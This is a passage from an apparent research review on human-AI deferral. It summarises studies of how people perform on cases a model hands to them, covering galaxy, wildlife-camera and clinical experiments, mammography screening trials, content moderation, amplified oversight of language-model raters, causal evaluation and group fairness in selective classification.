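|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worst on whichever class was most common. The average of their accuracies on the two classes was 75% in the first group, 74% in the second and 72% in the third, so their ability to tell the classes apart hardly changed, but how often they gave each answer did. In the second group, 90% of the galaxies were smooth, but people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. Someone who knew the proportions could have been right 90% of the time by answering "smooth" for every photograph.

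Research on visual search had suggested the opposite result. Psychologists have found that airport screeners and radiologists reading mammograms miss rare targets, which is known as the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students in a multiple-choice exam, who start to doubt themselves when the correct answer is "B" five times in a row. In support, they report that when people in the two skewed groups changed their answer, they were more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. The group with the even mix did not show this decline.

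That last piece of evidence is weak because people who ignored runs would produce the same pattern. In the second group, long runs consist mostly of "smooth" answers, so a "non-smooth" answer usually ends them. Only about 20% of that group's "non-smooth" answers were correct, compared with 98% of its "smooth" ones. The statistical model allowed for differences between photographs, which may remove part of this effect but perhaps not all of it. The main result does not depend on the explanation.

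The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and a radiologist with years of experience may have firmer views about what is common. As a remedy, Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test this.

### Telling people that the model deferred

People may also respond to the message that accompanies a case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether an animal was present. Their system deferred to volunteers when the model's score fell within a range chosen to maximise the combined accuracy of model and volunteers. On past labels, the model was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. Choosing perfectly between the two on each photograph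 would have raised accuracy to 99.4%.

They then showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. Two of these accuracies are calculated from the reported averages:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note about deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
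| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The note helped, perhaps because people looked harder at a photograph they expected to be difficult. Showing the model's prediction did harm overall. Without the note, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. At those rates, showing predictions helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred cases. The model was right on half of the deferred photographs in this experiment, by design, and on 57.7% of all the photographs the system deferred. Deferred cases are the ones on which a model is least reliable, so its accuracy on them will often be too low for its predictions to help.

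Accuracy was also far below the 96.1% in the old records. Different people and a sample balanced between the model's right and wrong answers may explain part of the gap. But people also did worse on the photographs the model got wrong. With the predictions hidden, they were right on 50.5% of those, which is no better than guessing, and on 66.3% of the ones the model got right. An expert's average accuracy over all cases is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on deferred ones.

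Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that a note about deferral can also cause harm. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients based on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have several at once, and each has its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients unaided and then six more with a model's help. For half of the clinicians, the system hid the model's wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. It also hid a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect rejector.

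The results below cover only the conditions on which the model was wrong or its prediction was marked for hiding:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, with a note | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than usual. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it was not. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. In the camera study, by contrast, people answered only one question about each photograph, so they had no partial set of answers to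 misread.

Clinicians always saw the unaided cases first, and missed treatments rose by about as much in both groups, so tiredness or haste in the later cases could explain some of the increase. The rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. The comparison by experience was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

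Other studies also suggest that showing people uncertain predictions is a bad idea. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which a model's help did not improve readings on average and its uncertain suggestions made them worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads the group behind that study, proposed that software read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, getting help only when they are unsure themselves.

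### CoDoC and the records of past readings

Most clinical evidence for deferral comes from replaying old decisions. The best-known example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* and published in *Nature Medicine* the following year. CoDoC works with any diagnostic software that gives a score, and leaves the software unchanged. For each past case, it learns from the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result.

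For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the software does better, using a weight that balances sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) against specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). Suppose 2% of all cancers and 1% of healthy women have scores in a narrow band that the software classifies as "no cancer". If a radiologist finds half of those cancers but wrongly recalls a tenth of those healthy women, deferring these cases to the radiologist raises sensitivity by 1 point and lowers specificity by 0.1 points. CoDoC therefore defers them unless specificity is weighted more than ten times as heavily as sensitivity. It also smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which improved results when there were few past cases to learn from.

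Unlike a plain confidence threshold, CoDoC learns from expert error. But it handles all patients with the same score the same way, as do the fitted thresholds of Madras and colleagues.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. In the versions below, deferred cases went through this full process:

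| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although it never received the patients' ages. In that group, the software cleared fewer healthy women than radiologists did. CoDoC made up much of that shortfall but did not beat the radiologists.

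CoDoC can improve results only if the experts have an advantage on the cases it hands to them. In a test of five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved three. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC choose up to ten ranges of scores in which to defer, and even trained it on the test cases. It still gained almost nothing, so no rule based on those products' scores could have made the radiologists' opinions useful.

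All of these radiologists had given their opinions before CoDoC existed, so it could not have affected their accuracy. In the English test, CoDoC's sensitivity was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of double reading, a gain of about 14 of the 414 cancers. That gain would disappear if radiologists who saw only the deferred mammograms missed 14 more cancers than the records show. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver disease on CT scans, which reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. This saves more effort than CoDoC did, but it does not show how radiologists would perform on the remaining cases in daily practice.

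### Screening trials with live readers

Prospective trials avoid this problem because radiologists read the mammograms after the software has sorted them. In the Swedish trial MASAI, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

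Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main results for 105,934 women, randomly assigned to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading:

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

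An interval cancer is one that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial still met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031).

MASAI tested a complete workflow, including any reactions radiologists had to it, and the workflow performed well. The trial provides less evidence about learning to defer, because a radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never gave the final answer, and the cut-off depended on the software's score rather than on where radiologists tend to err. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of helping radiologists find suspicious areas.

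Another trial, published in 2026, went further and left low-risk mammograms without any human reading. This is deferral in the full sense, with a rule based only on the software's risk estimate. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back for more tests was 14.8% higher than with standard reading, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set.

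The people who receive flagged cases can also undo the benefit. CMOtech UK reports that in a large simulation with British radiologists, arbitration panels occasionally overruled the software when it flagged cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected. Live screening should provide evidence on a larger scale. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says that recruitment has begun for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says the trial will last three years.

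The studies differ in what determines who decides, and in whether anyone observed people's reactions:

| Study | What determines who decides | Learns from human errors | Observes people's reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | A range of scores fitted to past human labels | Yes | Yes |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Ranges of scores fitted to clinicians' opinions and outcomes | Yes | No |
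| Jabbour and colleagues | Known errors of the model, with some noise | No | Yes |
| Gommers and colleagues | A fixed cut-off on the software's score | No | Yes |

None of the clinical studies in this table both learned from clinicians' errors and observed how clinicians then handled the deferred cases.

### When people write the rules

In content moderation, people can decide in advance where to trust the model, an approach called conditional delegation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022). They write keyword rules to select the comments for which the model's decision will be used, and moderators handle the others. This is a cluster rule, except that people choose the clusters by judgement instead of measuring accuracy in each one.

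Suppose a model flags 1,000 comments as abusive and is right about 700. After looking through examples, a moderator notices that the flags are nearly always right when a comment contains one of a dozen insults. If 400 flagged comments contain such a word and 380 of them are abusive, the platform can remove those 400 automatically, 20 of them wrongly. People then review the other 600, of which 320 are abusive.

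Lai and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with two sets of comments, one similar to the model's training data and one different. They found that people's rules could improve on the model working alone. The approach is attractive for data unlike the training set because it doesn't require a large set of labelled cases from the new source. People can use their knowledge of language to guess where a model will fail, and one rule covers thousands of comments, too many to judge one by one.

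The rules identify where the model is good, but not whether moderators are better elsewhere. They also change which comments moderators review. In the example, 53% of the comments under review are abusive, down from 70%, and the remaining comments are the less obvious ones. A platform that had measured its moderators' accuracy on all flagged comments would probably overestimate their accuracy on those that remain.

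### Rating the answers of language models

Developers of language models need ratings of the models' answers for training and safety checks, and they increasingly use a second model as the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide this work between people and AI when checking whether statements in an answer are true. Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform them.

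The method keeps the AI rater's verdict where its confidence is high and uses a person's verdict elsewhere. The combination was more accurate than either the AI rater or the people alone. Like Chow's rule, the method relies only on confidence, so it helps only if people do better than the AI rater on the statements where its confidence is low.

Routing by confidence does not always work this well, and in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* it barely raised accuracy. As AI raters improve, people will receive fewer and harder statements, so a developer will be less and less able to judge how accurate they are on these from their accuracy on earlier, easier ones.

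Jain and colleagues then gave people an AI assistant for checking facts, which improved their accuracy further. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but were better at judging when to trust it if it displayed only search results and evidence. The camera study also suggests that people do better without a machine's opinion on cases where the machine is uncertain.

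### Measuring what deferral changed

A hospital with a working system will want to know whether deferral made its decisions more accurate. Comparing accuracy on deferred and kept scans does not answer this, because the deferred scans are harder. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment. Each deferred scan has two potential outcomes: whether the final answer is right if the radiologist gives it, and whether it is right if the classifier does. The effect of deferring scan i is

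$$\tau_i = \mathbf{1}[M_i = Y_i] - \mathbf{1}[f(X_i) = Y_i],$$

where f(X) is now the class that the classifier would have chosen. This is the same score of 1, 0 or −1 that measures the radiologist's lead in a cluster.

If the hospital stores the classifier's answer even when the system defers, it can calculate how deferral affected accuracy across all deferred scans with a known diagnosis. Suppose the system defers 200 of 1,000 scans, the radiologist reads 150 of them correctly, and the classifier would have got 130 right. Deferral then raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on those scans and by 2 points overall.

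Many systems never record their own answer for the cases they defer. For these systems, Palomba and colleagues use a regression discontinuity design, a method from economics that compares cases on either side of a cut-off. If the system defers below a confidence of 0.80, scans at 0.79 and 0.81 should be almost equally difficult, but a radiologist decides the first and the classifier decides the second. If the final answer is right on 86% of scans just below the cut-off and 81% just above it, deferral raises accuracy there by about 5 percentage points. The comparison is valid only if nothing else, such as the routing of urgent cases, changes abruptly at 0.80. It also doesn't measure the effect of deferral on scans far from the cut-off, such as those at 0.55.

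Both versions use the answers people gave while the system was running, so they include any reaction to being handed the case but do not isolate it. To isolate it, the hospital would have to vary the message or the mix at random, as the camera and galaxy studies did.

Causal methods of this kind normally assume that the outcome for one case does not depend on how the system treats the others. The galaxy study suggests that this assumption can fail, because adding many smooth galaxies changed how people classified the rest. An effect measured at one cut-off then describes the current system fairly but may not hold at another cut-off. If the hospital moved the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90, the radiologist would receive a new mix of scans and might read even the old ones differently. A randomised trial that compares two complete ways of working, such as MASAI, does not need the assumption.

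### Accuracy gaps when a model declines

A model that declines cases when its confidence is low can become more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) showed this on five datasets of images and text. The problem was greatest where the model had learned a misleading shortcut. For example, a model that recognises water birds partly by the water behind them will be confidently wrong about a duck in a forest.

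The following invented example has a large group on which the shortcut works and a small one on which it fails:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Confident answers, and how many are right | 850, of which 830 | 50, of which 15 |
| Unsure answers, and how many are right | 150, of which 90 | 50, of which 30 |
| Accuracy if the model answers everything | 92% | 45% |
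| Accuracy if it declines when unsure | 98% | 30% |

Overall accuracy on the answered cases rises from 88% to 94%, but the gap between the groups widens from 47 to 68 percentage points. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, declining more often raises a group's accuracy if the model is initially right on more than half of the group's cases and lowers it if the model is right on fewer than half. When they trained models to perform about equally well across groups, declining improved every group's accuracy.

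*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) proved another sufficient condition: declining helps every group if the model's score means the same thing in each. When a classifier's confidence is accurate within a group, its accuracy on the cases it answers equals its average confidence on them, which never falls as the threshold rises. The small group in the example breaks this condition because the model is right on only 30% of its confident answers there. Calibrating the model separately for each group would lower those confidences, and the model would then decline the cases. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem and a similar remedy for models that predict numbers.

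These results cover only the cases the model answers. The people who answer the deferred cases also affect the accuracy gap between the two groups. If a doctor is right on 90% of those cases in both groups, the whole system is right on 96.5% of the large group and 60% of the small one. The gap is then 36.5 points, down from 47 when the model answered every case, even though the gap among the model's own answers grew.

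The small group's 35 confident errors remain, because a rule based on the model's confidence never sends them to the doctor. A rejector trained on both the model's and the doctor's errors could send them if the group's cases can be identified from the inputs, as Madras and colleagues found in 2018 with simulated experts. The doctor would then receive 250 cases, including all 100 from the small group. That group would make up 40% of the doctor's cases, compared with 9% of all cases, and the doctor's accuracy on it would need to be measured again with that mix.
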